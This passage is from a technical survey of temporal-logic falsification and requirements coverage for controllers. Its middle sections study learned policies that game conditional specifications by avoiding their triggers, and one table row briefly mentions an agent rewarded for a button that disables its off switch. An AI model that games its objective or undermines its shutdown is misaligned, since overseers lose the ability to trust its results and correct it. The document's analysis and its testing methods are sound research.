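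Their input generator instead holds the throttle low for half a second, raises it within 0.05 seconds and holds it high for another half second. The optimiser chooses the time of the jump. Because that time is known, the program can remove the trigger from the formula and score only the response required after the jump. The generator also excludes spikes that rise and fall back within 0.05 seconds, which the logical trigger unintentionally allows.

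With the error bound relaxed to 0.02, this method found violations in 83 per cent of 30 searches for upward jumps and 70 per cent for downward ones. The baseline found none, but it used 34 fixed pulses and no optimiser, while each search could run up to 800 simulations. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from building in the trigger.

Violations were common at 0.02, even though the earlier group had needed 0.008. This may be because Prabhu and Savaliya's control points are two seconds apart, so the throttle can keep moving while the error is being checked. The 2017 requirement was meant for a throttle that stays constant during the check.

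### Scoring only the response

Interface-aware STL changes the score rather than the inputs. The previous section introduced its two measures, output robustness and input vacuity, as checks on recorded traces. Ferrère and colleagues also used output robustness to guide a search.

To compute output robustness, software treats a comparison that involves only inputs as +∞ if it is true and −∞ if it is false. Comparisons that involve outputs keep their ordinary margins. For a conditional formula whose trigger concerns only inputs and whose response concerns outputs, this gives:

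- **Trigger false:** the implication scores +∞, so "always" ignores that moment.
- **Trigger true:** the implication scores the margin of the response.

The run's score is then the worst response among the moments when the trigger occurred. Input vacuity instead keeps the margins for inputs and counts comparisons with outputs as 0. An implication's score is therefore the input's distance from the trigger until the trigger occurs, and 0 afterwards.

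In one of their examples, whenever the request signal is at least 4, the grant signal must reach at least 4 within two time units. The requests reach 5, but the grants reach only 1. Ordinary robustness is −1 because the requests are 1 above the threshold, and lowering them below 4 would remove the need for a grant. Output robustness is −3 because the grants are 3 below the threshold.

Ferrère and colleagues ran their falsification experiment on the pedal requirement from the previous section, with its threshold of 10 degrees. The search started from a step of 10.1 degrees. With the pedal angle in degrees, ordinary robustness and output robustness gave the same score, and both searches found the same violation. They then expressed the angle in revolutions, which changed the threshold to 0.028 but left the requirement the same. The search with ordinary robustness stayed at 0.028 for all 100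 iterations, while the search with output robustness found a violation after 88.

While the pedal is still, the run is one full threshold away from the trigger. Measured in degrees, that distance is 10, and those moments never set the score because the response's margin can never exceed 0.147. Measured in revolutions, the distance is 0.028, which is small enough to set the score however large the step is.

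This is one search from one starting point, so it shows that the fault can occur but not how often. The starting point also mattered, because output robustness is infinite for every input that doesn't trigger the formula. A search that began with such inputs would have no differences in robustness to guide it, but input vacuity could guide it to the trigger.

A much larger model, of an air controller for a hydrogen fuel cell, has close to 4,000 blocks. There, a true-or-false trigger kept ordinary robustness at 0.5 for most of the search. Output robustness varied more informatively, but neither search found a violation. The transmission formulas mention only outputs, so their output robustness is the same as their ordinary robustness.

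### Rewriting requirements and adding up scores

Engineers often write requirements as block diagrams in Simulink, whose final signal is 1 while the requirement holds and 0 when it fails. An optimiser can't tell from such a signal how close the system is to violating the requirement. Lidén Eddeland, Claessen and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, translate these diagrams into STL. Their program works backwards from the final signal and builds a table that pairs each condition with what must hold under it.

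One of their diagrams requires the speed v to stay below 50 km/h in third gear or lower and below 200 otherwise. If g stands for "third gear or lower", there are two equivalent ways to write this:

- `(g → v < 50)  and  (not g → v < 200)`
- `(g and v < 50)  or  (not g and v < 200)`

Suppose the car is in third gear at 30 km/h and the program scores g as gear < 3.5. The first version has a robustness of 20, the difference between the car's speed and the speed limit. The second has a robustness of 0.5, which measures only how close the car is to leaving third gear. A translator therefore has to choose a version that is logically correct and also helps the search.

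Requirements about time are harder to translate because in Simulink they usually involve feedback loops. Unrolling the loop for a simple ten-second limit, sampled every 0.01 seconds, produces a formula of more than 31,000 characters. Templates keep the formula short when the loop has a familiar form. Otherwise the program can treat the loop's output as a separate signal, but if that signal is only ever 0 or 1, it again provides no measure of distance. The method made falsification possible for 58 requirements on one Volvo model and 36 on another, and Volvo now runs it continuously. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues don't report how many defects it found.

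They also tested a different way to score formulas, called additive semantics. If the trigger is false by d and the response holds by r, the implication scores

`k × d + r`

instead of the larger of d and r. The constant k gives extra weight to reaching the trigger. Take a car at 3,000 rpm under the fourth-gear requirement above, with k = 1,000. In third gear the implication scores 500 + 500 = 1,000, and in fourth gear it scores 500. Ordinary robustness is 500 in both cases, so only the additive score rewards the change of gear. "Always" also combines the scores from every moment, with more weight on the low ones, instead of keeping only the lowest.

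They ran 20 searches of up to 1,000 simulations for each formula and setting. The last column below shows a baseline in which every passing run gets the same score.

| Conditional formula | Ordinary | Additive | Pass or fail only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth gear and throttle at 45–50 → engine below 3,000 rpm | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Same, below 3,500 rpm | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Shift into a gear → stay in it for 1 second | 12 | 4 | 13 |
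| Throttle change → air-fuel error under 0.17 | 7 | 2 | 3 |

The additive score made a large difference in the second row, where the trigger needs a particular gear and a narrow throttle range at the same time. It did worse in the last two. In the third row, both sides of the arrow check whether the gear equals a given number, and the system gives such a check a fixed score, however far off the gear is. Neither method had distances to use, which may be why the pass-or-fail baseline did just as well. In the fourth row, the throttle switches back and forth by design, so the trigger is satisfied without any search. These results fit the idea that additive scoring helps when the trigger is hard to satisfy, although one success is weak evidence for it.

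### Conditional requirements in the 2026 competition

Several of the ARCH-COMP formulas are conditional. The table uses results from Khandait and colleagues to show in how many of ten runs each tool found a violation under the stricter input rules.

| Formula | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | ForeSee | GLLMPro | ConBO-LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFC27: throttle jump → small air-fuel error | 0 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
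| AT5, first gear: shift in → stay 2.5 seconds | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AT6b: engine below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds → speed below 50 for 8 seconds | 10 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| NN: magnet, coefficient 0.03 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| NN: magnet, coefficient 0.04 | 4 | 1 | – | 5 | 10 | 0 |

ARIsTEO searches an approximation of the model that takes little compute to run, and GLLMPro uses a language model to generate inputs. ForeSee works on one part of the formula at a time, so it never has to compare values measured in gears with values measured in revolutions. ATheNA combines robustness with a score that an engineer writes by hand. ConBO-LS is at a disadvantage because it had to share 1,500 simulations among all the formulas for a model.

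For the first-gear formula, the shape of the inputs matters more than the search method. Under the stricter rules, throttle and brake can jump every five seconds, and random sampling needed only 20.5 simulations on average. Under the looser rules, ConBO-LS used smooth curves and failed in all ten runs, while random sampling succeeded once and ATheNA five times. ForeSee used piecewise-constant inputs under both sets of rules and succeeded in all ten runs under each. For this formula, ATheNA ran with the weight of robustness set to zero and relied entirely on a handwritten score designed to steer the search toward a particular sequence of throttle positions.

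Mixed units probably help the search on AT6b. The score is either the peak engine speed minus 3,000 or 50 minus the peak speed in the first eight seconds, whichever is larger. A run that peaks at 3,400 rpm scores at least 400, while a gentle run that reaches 2,900 rpm and a speed of 40 scores 10. This difference pushes the search towards runs in which the trigger holds. Even so, random sampling matched or beat every guided tool in the table.

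The magnet formula has no problem with units because both sides of its arrow compare the same error with the same threshold. The stricter rules also make the reference signal consist of three constant segments, so almost every random input contains a step large enough to trigger the formula. The 0.04 version must therefore be harder because of the response.

A rare trigger probably doesn't explain why random sampling never falsified AFC27. Under the stricter rules, the throttle takes ten constant values between 0 and 61.2 degrees. If a program draws them uniformly and independently, about 47 per cent of the inputs contain a jump that triggers the formula. Ten runs of 1,500 simulations would then include about 7,000 tests that triggered the formula, all of which passed.

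That is hard to reconcile with the other results. ForeSee needed only 2.5 simulations on average and GLLMPro 1.3. In the 2017 experiment, with the same bound of 0.008, uniform sampling succeeded in 7 of 50 runs of 100 tests. At that rate, a run of 1,500 tests would have about a 90 per cent chance of success. A difference in how the teams set up the model or its inputs seems more likely than bad luck. The competition doesn't report how many simulations triggered each formula, and that count would help settle the question.

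## Learned controllers that satisfy a formula by avoiding its trigger

A falsification tool tries to make a formula's trigger occur so that it can test the response, but training may have taught the controller to prevent the trigger. If a policy, the rule by which a learned controller chooses its actions, is rewarded for satisfying "if a then b", it can earn that reward by responding correctly to a or, often more easily, by preventing a.

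A controller can avoid a trigger only if it has some influence over it. The levitating magnet's controller can't prevent the jump in the reference, which comes from outside, but a gearbox controls its own shifts. One of the transmission requirements forbids leaving first gear within 2.5 seconds of shifting into it. A learned gearbox could satisfy this on every journey by pulling away in first, shifting up and never returning to first. The car would then have to pull away from each red light in second gear. A campaign that varied the throttle and brake would find no violation, however long it ran.

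### How a reward can favour avoidance

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) proposes using a formula's robustness as the reward and reports that this produced better policies faster than heuristic rewards did.

With a conditional formula, robustness can pay more for avoiding the trigger than for a good response. Suppose a car must satisfy

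`G( gap < 10  →  F[0,2](speed < 5) )`

A formula might require the speed to fall below 5 metres per second within two seconds whenever the gap to the car ahead is under 10 metres. One policy never comes closer than 40 metres, which is 30 metres from the trigger, so its run has a robustness of 30. Another policy closes to 8 metres and brakes to a standstill in time. Its run scores at most 5, because a stationary car is only 5 metres per second below the speed threshold. Training that maximises robustness will favour the first policy, which never has to brake at close range.

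A reward that records only pass or fail treats the two policies alike. Details of the training then decide which one the learner finds.

### Two paths across a frozen lake

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, by Lorenzo Bacchiani, examines this choice in FrozenLake, a standard exercise in which an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. One square has the label "act" and another the label "reset". The formula is in linear temporal logic over finite traces, so each run ends after a fixed number of steps:

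`F goal  and  G ¬hole  and  G(act → F reset)`

The agent must reach the goal and stay out of the holes. If it steps on "act", it must visit "reset" before the run ends.

Two paths reach the goal in eight moves without touching a hole. One crosses "act" and later "reset", and the other never touches "act". Both satisfy the formula and earn the same task reward, so success rates would not distinguish them.

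The classical vacuity test replaces "reset" with "false", which turns the last clause into G ¬act. The path that avoids "act" still satisfies the changed formula, so it did not need to visit "reset" to satisfy the original. The other path now fails, so its visit to "reset" was necessary.

*Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules* (Brindise and Langbort, 2023) presents an algorithm that labels such a rule at each step as active, satisfied, inactive or violated. The algorithm needs only the recorded run, so it works even when nobody can read the policy. On the avoiding path, "if act, then eventually reset" is inactive at every step because nothing triggers it. On the other path, the rule is active from the step on "act" until the agent reaches "reset", which satisfies it, and is inactive afterwards.

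Under Brindise and Langbort's definitions, a formula has a trigger only if its outermost operator is an implication. The outermost operator of G(act → F reset) is G ("always"), so the full clause counts as active at every step of both paths. The user therefore has to ask about act → F reset, without the G.

### Measuring avoidance across a policy's runs

A policy may behave differently from run to run, so Bacchiani defines *conditional vacuity* as the share of satisfying runs in which the clause wasn't needed to satisfy the formula. If 80 of 100 runs satisfy the formula, and 60 of those would still satisfy it with "reset" impossible, the conditional vacuity is 60/80, or 0.75. Runs that violate the formula don't count. Otherwise a policy could appear to use the clause merely because it often failed. If no run satisfies the formula, the measure is undefined.

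A policy can have high conditional vacuity without having a choice, because the environment may make the trigger impossible. The *environmental floor* is the lowest conditional vacuity that any policy can reach while satisfying the formula with at least a given probability. In FrozenLake the floor is 0, because the path through "act" and "reset" satisfies the formula and uses the clause.

The last measure, the *excess*, compares a policy with others that are about as good. A policy's peers are the trained policies whose probability of satisfying the formula is within 0.02 of its own and whose task reward differs from its own by at most 5 per cent of the full reward range. The excess is the policy's conditional vacuity minus the average for its peers.

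### What the reward changed in FrozenLake

Bacchiani trained 50 policies with each of three reward functions. The first was based only on the task, not the formula. The second, called sparse, gave a reward at the end of a run if the run satisfied the formula. The third, called shaped, added small rewards during the run as it came closer to satisfying the formula.

With the sparse reward, 44 of the 50 policies were more vacuous than their peers, and the mean excess was +0.237 (95 per cent interval +0.145 to +0.325). The mean excess was −0.165 (−0.270 to −0.060) with the shaped reward and −0.073 with the task reward, though the interval for the task reward included zero.

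These averages are easier to judge as counts. FrozenLake's dynamics are deterministic here, so a trained policy that always picks its best-rated action follows a single path, and its conditional vacuity is either 0 or 1. The three averages match the following counts to three decimal places. The counts exclude one policy trained on the task reward because it never satisfied the formula.

| Reward | Policies that avoided "act" | Mean excess |
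|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 44 of 50 | +0.237 |
| Task only | 28 of 49 | −0.073 |
| Shaped | 24 of 50 | −0.165 |

The sparse reward clearly led to more avoidance. But the shaped reward's figure is negative largely because its peers include the sparse policies. Chance could easily explain the gap between 24 of 50 and 28 of 49, so the experiment doesn't show that shaping encourages a policy to use the clause more than training that ignores the formula does.

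One plausible reason for the sparse result is that a half-trained agent that has stepped on "act" still has to find "reset", and will often run out of time. Its first rewards would then come mostly from paths that avoid "act", and it would repeat those paths. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

The FrozenLake pattern is what Bacchiani calls "matched excess", one of six regimes that the study distinguishes:

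| Regime | In plain words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matched excess | Equally good policies use the clause differently, and the kind of reward affects which use they learn | FrozenLake |
| Invariance | The clause plays the same role whatever the reward | Taxi, Water Tank |
| Attenuation | Policies use the clause differently, but the kind of reward doesn't explain why | An office robot that may collect coffee or mail first |
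| Trade-off | The task reward and the formula favour different policies | A button that earns the agent more but disables its off switch |
| Learnability or stability split | Some rewards don't reliably produce a satisfying policy | A grid task that shaping solved in 28 of 28 runs and the other rewards in none |
| Ablation hazard | Changing the clause and retraining would not be a valid experiment | Most clauses in published formulas |

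### Taxi and Water Tank

In Taxi, an agent picks up a passenger and drops them off. Bacchiani added a clause requiring an agent that enters a maintenance-warning situation to visit a maintenance location later. He trained five policies with each reward and gave them 22 steps per run. All the policies completed the task, but none triggered the warning, so the runs did not test whether they would make the visit.

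Bacchiani concludes that the environment determined the clause's role. The reported evidence for Taxi is that all 15 policies behaved alike, but this could also happen if all three rewards pushed learners towards the same shortcut. The environmental floor would distinguish these explanations. A floor of 1 would mean that no satisfying policy could trigger the warning and still need the visit, while a floor of 0 would mean that the learners avoided a situation they could have handled.

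In Water Tank, the controller must keep the water level within bounds by opening and closing a valve, and after each switch it must stay in the new mode for a minimum time. Every policy trained with the sparse or shaped reward exercised the switching clauses, giving a conditional vacuity of 0. A valve that never moved would eventually let the tank overflow or run low, so the formula's other clauses prevent the controller from satisfying it by never switching. The gearbox formula has no clause that forces the gearbox back into first gear.

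### Why deleting a clause and retraining may show nothing

An engineer might test whether the reset clause influenced training by deleting it, retraining and comparing the policies. Bacchiani proves a theorem about the limits of this experiment.

We call the original formula strong and the version without the clause weak. Any run that satisfies the strong formula also satisfies the weak one. By the theorem, any policy that satisfies the strong formula with probability 1 is optimal for training on either formula, with either the sparse or the shaped reward.

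1. The sparse reward pays exactly when a run satisfies the formula, so no policy can do better than to satisfy it every time.
2. A policy that always satisfies the strong formula always satisfies the weak one too. It therefore earns the maximum sparse reward under both.
3. The shaped reward adds, at each step, the change in a score Φ that depends on how close the run is to satisfying the formula. Over a run of H steps, these changes cancel except at the ends:

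`(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_H − Φ_{H−1})  =  Φ_H − Φ₀`

4. The policy has no influence on Φ₀. Φ_H takes one value if the run satisfied the formula and a lower value if it didn't. The expected shaped reward is therefore c + k × (probability of satisfaction), with k positive, and the same policies are optimal as before.

In FrozenLake, both eight-move paths are optimal with or without the reset clause. If the first training run ends on one path and the second on the other, the difference may come only from how the learner broke the tie.

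The theorem therefore means that a single pair of training runs is nearly worthless as evidence, and that even a large experiment might find no difference. But if, across many random seeds, deleting the clause consistently changed the share of policies that avoid "act", the clause would have influenced training by changing how learners break ties. The FrozenLake comparison between sparse and task-only reward found such an effect among equally good policies.

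There are also practical obstacles to weakening a formula and retraining. Bacchiani examined 173 published task specifications containing 4,526 places where a formula could be weakened, and only 631 of these places, about 14 per cent, passed a set of basic checks. The most common problem was a collision, in which weakening one part gives the same result as weakening another, so retraining can't show which part mattered.

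As a control, Bacchiani trained 50 policies to visit the "act" square and 50 to avoid it. Neither goal implies the other, so the theorem doesn't apply, and both allow the same task reward. Every policy learned its assigned goal. A statistical distance between where the two groups spent their time was 0.618, above the 0.026 threshold for differences due to random seeds. This confirms that the measurement can detect an influence on training when one exists. It is weak evidence about ordinary clauses, because groups trained to visit and avoid the same square were bound to differ in how often they visited it.

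### From small grids to continuous control

All these results come from worlds with a small number of states. The learner stores a value for every state and action in a table, which lets Bacchiani compute the best possible policy exactly. The matched-excess result comes only from FrozenLake, though Bacchiani also checked it with a second learning algorithm, larger and smaller rewards, and different training settings. The formulas contain no real-valued signals or deadlines in seconds, and Bacchiani leaves neural networks and continuous control to future work.

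Conditional vacuity carries over easily to STL, since a monitor can check whether the antecedent ever held in each passing trace. However, the share of passing traces in which it never held depends on the inputs, and a falsification tool selects inputs that differ from those in ordinary use.

The environmental floor is much harder to compute for a car than for a grid, but an engineer may not need its exact value. If the learned gearbox replaces a hand-written one, the engineer can run both on the same inputs. If the old gearbox shifts down into first and meets the requirement, while the new one never shifts down, then the floor is below 1 and the avoidance is due to the new controller rather than the environment.

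Experiments on continuous control haven't yet properly tested whether learned controllers satisfy a formula by avoiding its trigger. *Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems for Real-Time Specifications through Causation-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained neural networks on STL formulas for four simulated systems. For example, a one-legged robot had to stay upright and repeatedly reach a forward speed of 0.5 within 15 steps. None of the four formulas is conditional, so there was no trigger to avoid. The evaluation also counted only satisfaction and safety violations, so it would have scored a policy that avoided a trigger as a success.

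On another task, a robot had to reach a goal within 40 steps while avoiding hazards. No policy satisfied the full formula, because the robot started so far from the goal that it needed about 200 steps to reach it. Conditional vacuity would therefore be undefined on this task.

Tang and colleagues also changed the reward to measure how far the current state is from causing a violation. Ordinary robustness can hide what happens after a first violation, because the score for "always" depends only on the worst moment. With the new reward, the one-legged robot satisfied its full formula in 83 per cent of tests, against 62 per cent with ordinary robustness.

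The new reward would probably not discourage avoidance, though. When a conditional formula's response concerns the same moment as its trigger, the reward before smoothing equals the implication's ordinary robustness at every step, so a policy could still increase its reward by moving away from the trigger.

### When avoidance is the right behaviour

When two policies are otherwise equally good, Bacchiani advises engineers to prefer the one that exercises the clause, or to retrain towards exercising it. This is poor advice when the trigger is a hazard. If a formula requires an overheated battery to shut down within five seconds, the better policy is the one that never overheats the battery. The car's policy of staying 40 metres back is also sensible, at least on a motorway.

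The controller's response to the trigger still needs testing in such cases. A faulty sensor or a hot day may cause the trigger anyway, and the policy may then face a situation that was rare in training. Bacchiani's other recommendation, to add tests that force the trigger, works well here. An engineer can start the simulation with the battery already too hot, or the gap already at 8 metres, and see what the controller does.

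Avoiding the trigger is a fault when the system exists to respond to it. A server that blocks requests so that it never has to acknowledge one satisfies its formula but is useless. The gearbox that never returns to first gear is a milder case. In both cases the specification lacks a requirement, for example that the gearbox select first gear whenever the car pulls away. Adding the missing requirement would help more than adjusting the reward.

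The formula G(a → b) looks the same whether its trigger is a hazard or a demand. In FrozenLake, the trigger "act" is neither, because nothing in the example makes it good or bad to step there. The policies that avoid it therefore aren't defective, but nobody has seen them perform a reset.

### Asking for more than satisfaction

The same problem arises in reactive synthesis, where a program builds a controller from a formula of the form "assumption → guarantee". The assumption describes how the environment should behave. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares the resulting controller to a coach who promises a win if no player gets injured, and who can keep the promise by injuring a player.

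In the formal example, the environment must keep making requests forever but may not repeat a request before it gets a grant. If the environment meets these assumptions, the system must grant each request at the next step. A system that never grants anything satisfies the formula, because after the first request the environment must break an assumption, either by requesting again too early or by staying silent forever.

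Bloem and colleagues describe the problem in terms of payoffs. Only the order of the numbers within each column matters.

| Outcome | Standard | Favours the guarantee | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption fails, guarantee fails | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Assumption holds, guarantee fails | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Assumption fails, guarantee holds | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Both hold | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Under the standard payoffs, a system that sabotages the assumption does as well as one that satisfies the guarantee, whereas under the cooperative payoffs it earns nothing. One could train a policy with the cooperative payoffs, but only if the assumption describes normal conditions, such as healthy players. If it describes a hazard instead, the policy might drive up behind other cars in order to brake, because it earns the top payoff when both the assumption and the guarantee hold.

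Grading the truth of an implication doesn't remove the loophole either. In the logic used in *Being correct is not enough* (2021), formulas can be true to different degrees, and an implication is fully true when its response holds at least as strongly as its trigger. If the trigger fails only slightly and the response fails completely, the implication is therefore not fully true. But it is still fully true whenever the trigger doesn't hold at all.

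According to *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019), a good synthesis procedure would construct a system that satisfies its specification non-vacuously. One way to ensure this is to require, for each part of the formula, at least one possible run on which that part matters. For the gearbox, some run would have to include a shift down into first. This requirement is weak, since a gearbox that returned to first only after an hour at a standstill would meet it.

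*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) presents a stricter condition for a class of formulas that assume certain events keep happening. At every point in a run, the system must leave the environment some way to meet those assumptions. The system that never grants requests fails this condition after the first request.

A similar condition would distinguish the learned gearbox from the cautious car. No driver input can make the gearbox return to first, but the car ahead can always brake hard enough to close the gap. An engineer can check for this difference by giving an ordinary falsification tool the formula "the trigger never occurs". Any counterexample is an input that produces the trigger, and the engineer can use it to test the response. If the search finds none, the trigger may be impossible or just hard to reach, and comparison with another controller can help tell which.

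## Measuring how much of a formula the tests exercised

An input that produces the trigger can still leave most of a formula untested. In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) wrote 24 Chinese traffic laws as formulas in a language based on STL to test Baidu's driving system Apollo. Their formula for traffic lights has five conditional clauses. In one of them, if there is a red light at the junction just ahead and the car isn't turning right, its speed must fall below 0.5 km/h within three time steps.

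Suppose the car is already stopped in a queue when the light turns red. The run triggers the clause and satisfies it immediately, but it doesn't show whether the car can brake in time, or what it does at a red light when turning right. The trigger count is the same for this run as for one in which the car brakes hard and stops at the last permitted moment. *Requirements coverage* is a finer measure of how much of a formula a set of tests has exercised.

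### Modified condition/decision coverage

One way to measure how much of a formula the tests exercised is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which comes from testing aircraft software. In code such as "if a and b", the whole expression is a decision, and a and b are its conditions. MC/DC requires the tests to show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself. For "a and b", three tests are enough, one with both true, one with only a false, and one with only b false. Testing every combination would take 2ⁿ tests for n conditions, or 1,024 for ten.

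According to *EQ-Robin* (2025), certification standards often require MC/DC. The strictest version requires changing one condition while keeping all the others fixed. This is impossible when a condition appears twice, as in "(a and b) or a", according to *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025). A more lenient version, masking MC/DC, lets the other conditions change as long as they don't hide the effect of the one being tested.

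*Coverage Metrics for Requirements-Based Testing* (Whalen, Rajan and colleagues, 2006) applied the masking version to requirements. Aviation engineers write tests from the requirements but usually judge those tests by how much of the code they cover. If the programmers forgot a function, weak tests can cover all the existing code without revealing the omission.

### Unique first cause coverage

Tests of code should make each decision come out true in some runs and false in others. A requirement should always be true, so Whalen and colleagues look at the different ways in which a run can make it true. They call their measure *unique first cause* (UFC) coverage and define it for LTL. Written in LTL, and so without its deadline, the red-light clause has the form

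`G( (a and b) → F c )`

where a means that there is a red light just ahead, b that the car isn't turning right, and c that the car has stopped. Without the arrow, the part inside G is "not a, or not b, or F c". One part of an "or" is responsible for the result when all the others are false, which gives three cases:

| Responsible part | What must happen at some moment of the run |
|---|---|
| not a | No red light, the car isn't turning right, and it doesn't stop from then on |
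| not b | Red light, the car is turning right, and it doesn't stop from then on |
| F c | Red light, the car isn't turning right, and it stops then or later |

"Always" adds that the clause must also hold during the rest of the run. If P stands for the implication and p for one of the three cases, the test obligation is

`P U (p and G P)`

This means P holds throughout the run and p holds at some moment. A test suite has full UFC coverage of the clause if, for each of the three cases, some run meets the obligation.

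The obligation for "F c" only requires the trigger to occur in a passing run. The other two are useful even though the clause requires nothing of a car that is turning right. Suppose a car waits for green at every red light, even to turn right. It satisfies the clause and passes the trigger check, but none of its runs can meet the obligation for "not b". The condition about turning right makes no difference to the result, so the clause holds vacuously. A run that meets this obligation would violate the clause if the condition were deleted.

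When a formula uses "eventually", UFC coverage credits the condition that satisfies it first, hence the "first" in the name. Suppose a formula requires a driver to eventually brake or swerve, and the driver brakes at step 2 and swerves at step 5. UFC coverage credits the braking. A stricter rule, which credits a condition only if the formula would fail without it, would credit neither.

Whalen and colleagues also define a weaker version for runs that end too soon. Under this version, a run that ends before the acknowledgement in the earlier formula alarm U ack still counts, because the alarm has sounded up to then.

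### Results on a flight guidance system

Whalen and colleagues tried the measure on the part of a flight guidance system that decides which modes are active. A model checker had already proved that the model satisfied all 293 of its LTL requirements. To generate a test, they gave the model checker a formula stating that no run can meet a particular obligation. A counterexample is a run that meets the obligation.

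One study built three test suites and measured how much of the model each covered. The first suite had a single passing test per requirement, the second required each trigger to occur, and the third was built for unique first cause (UFC) coverage.

| | One test per requirement | Trigger occurs | UFC coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligations | 293 | 293 | 887 |
| Tests | 293 | 293 | 715 |
| Generation time | 3 min | 14 min | 35 min |
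| Variable values covered | 37.2% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| Transitions covered | 32.0% | 89.5% | 99.4% |
| Decisions covered | 46.4% | 85.8% | 83.0% |
| MC/DC of the model | 0.3% | 23.9% | 53.5% |

The one-test suite did badly because most of the requirements are conditional, and the model checker usually produced a run in which the trigger was false. Requiring the trigger to be true accounted for most of the improvement on the first three measures of the model. The UFC suite's main advantage was in MC/DC, which it more than doubled. It covered slightly fewer decisions than the trigger suite, apparently because the model checker happened to assign less useful values to signals that the requirements don't mention.

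Even the UFC suite achieved only about half of the possible MC/DC coverage. One reason is that many requirements refer to a named condition that is defined in the model. For example, "independent mode" stands for a combination of six signals, but a test for the requirement has to make it true in only one way. When Whalen and colleagues added the definition as a separate requirement, they got 13 more tests. An STL formula that uses a ready-made signal such as "stable" would hide that signal's logic in the same way.

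The remaining 172 obligations, 19 per cent of the total, produced no test because the model checker proved that no run of the model can meet them. Each one therefore points to a condition that makes no difference. Many of these cases were harmless, because the design did more than the requirement demanded. But Whalen and colleagues found the number "startling", and the cases exposed several weaknesses they hadn't known about in requirements that had all passed.

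Staats, Whalen and colleagues later found that stricter requirements coverage was also associated with better fault finding. NASA's requirements tool FRET now generates tests from requirements and reports their coverage.

### A formula as an automaton

UFC coverage captures little about timing. A car that stops at the first step after the light turns red gets the same coverage as one that stops at the third. In *Adaptive Testing for Specification Coverage*, Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues (2020) propose a measure that distinguishes these cases. They translate an STL formula into a *symbolic automaton*, a machine that reads a trace one sample at a time and moves between a finite number of locations. Each transition is labelled with a comparison between signals and numbers, and the machine takes the transition whose comparison holds.

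For example, suppose that whenever a driver presses the brake pedal by more than 10 degrees, the brake pressure must exceed 50 within two seconds:

`G( pedal > 10  →  F[0,2](pressure > 50) )`

With one sample per second, an automaton for this formula has four locations. In "Idle", no pedal press is waiting for a response. In "Waiting 1" and "Waiting 2", a press has gone one or two samples without enough pressure. "Violated" means the deadline has passed.

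| Transition | From | Condition | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Idle | pedal ≤ 10 | Idle |
| B | Idle | pedal > 10, pressure > 50 | Idle |
| C | Idle | pedal > 10, pressure ≤ 50 | Waiting 1 |
| D | Waiting 1 | pressure > 50 | Idle |
| E | Waiting 1 | pressure ≤ 50 | Waiting 2 |
| F | Waiting 2 | pressure > 50 | Idle |
| G | Waiting 2 | pressure ≤ 50 | Violated |
| H | Violated | anything | Violated |

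Location coverage is the share of locations that the tests visit, and transition coverage is the share of transitions they take. Consider two tests of four samples each:

| Test | Pedal | Pressure | Transitions taken | Location coverage | Transition coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick response | 0, 20, 20, 0 | 0, 30, 60, 70 | A, C, D, A | 2 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| Slow response | 0, 20, 20, 20 | 0, 10, 30, 60 | A, C, E, F | 3 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
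| Both together | | | A, C, D, E, F | 3 of 4 | 5 of 8 |

Both tests trigger the formula, but only the slow one shows a response at the last permitted moment. Neither test takes transition B, which requires the pressure to be high already when the driver presses the pedal. Pumping the brakes would probably produce this transition, so it is probably a useful test to add.

Transitions G and H are part of a violation, so correct brakes can reach at most three of the four locations and six of the eight transitions. A test campaign with 100 per cent coverage would have found a failure.

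The percentage also depends on the sampling rate. At ten samples per second, the same two-second deadline needs 22 locations, 20 of them for waiting. Brakes that always respond after half a second would visit only six of the 22, or 27 per cent, and faster brakes would score even lower. A target such as "80 per cent coverage of every formula" therefore makes little sense.

### Planning inputs that reach the rest

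Bartocci and colleagues also use the automaton to plan tests. They pick a location that no test has visited and treat reaching it as a game in which the tester chooses the inputs and the system responds with outputs. These outputs may happen to move the test towards the location, since they aren't chosen to prevent the tester from reaching it.

Suppose the target is "Waiting 2". The tester can press the pedal, but the automaton reaches "Waiting 1" only if the brakes keep the pressure at 50 or below. "Idle" is therefore a cooperative location, where progress depends on the system's response. "Violated" is a no-hope location because nothing leads out of it. If the formula applied only after the pedal had been down for two samples in a row, the automaton would also need a location for "down for one sample", and the tester could force the move there whatever the brakes did.

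The plan uses as few cooperative moves as possible. For a forced move, a solver picks a suitable input. For a cooperative move, particle swarm optimisation simulates many candidate inputs and shifts them towards the best ones found so far, until the system produces the required output. If the optimiser fails, the program removes that transition from its copy of the automaton and looks for another route.

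Bartocci and colleagues first tried the method on two small systems and one formula, which requires a response at once or one step later. The first system always responds at once. After 390 simulations, the tests had visited 40 per cent of the locations, which is all that the system can reach. The second system violates the formula. The tests visited every location in 133 simulations and entered the error location by two different transitions, each of which breaks a different part of the formula. An ordinary falsification search would have stopped at the first violation.

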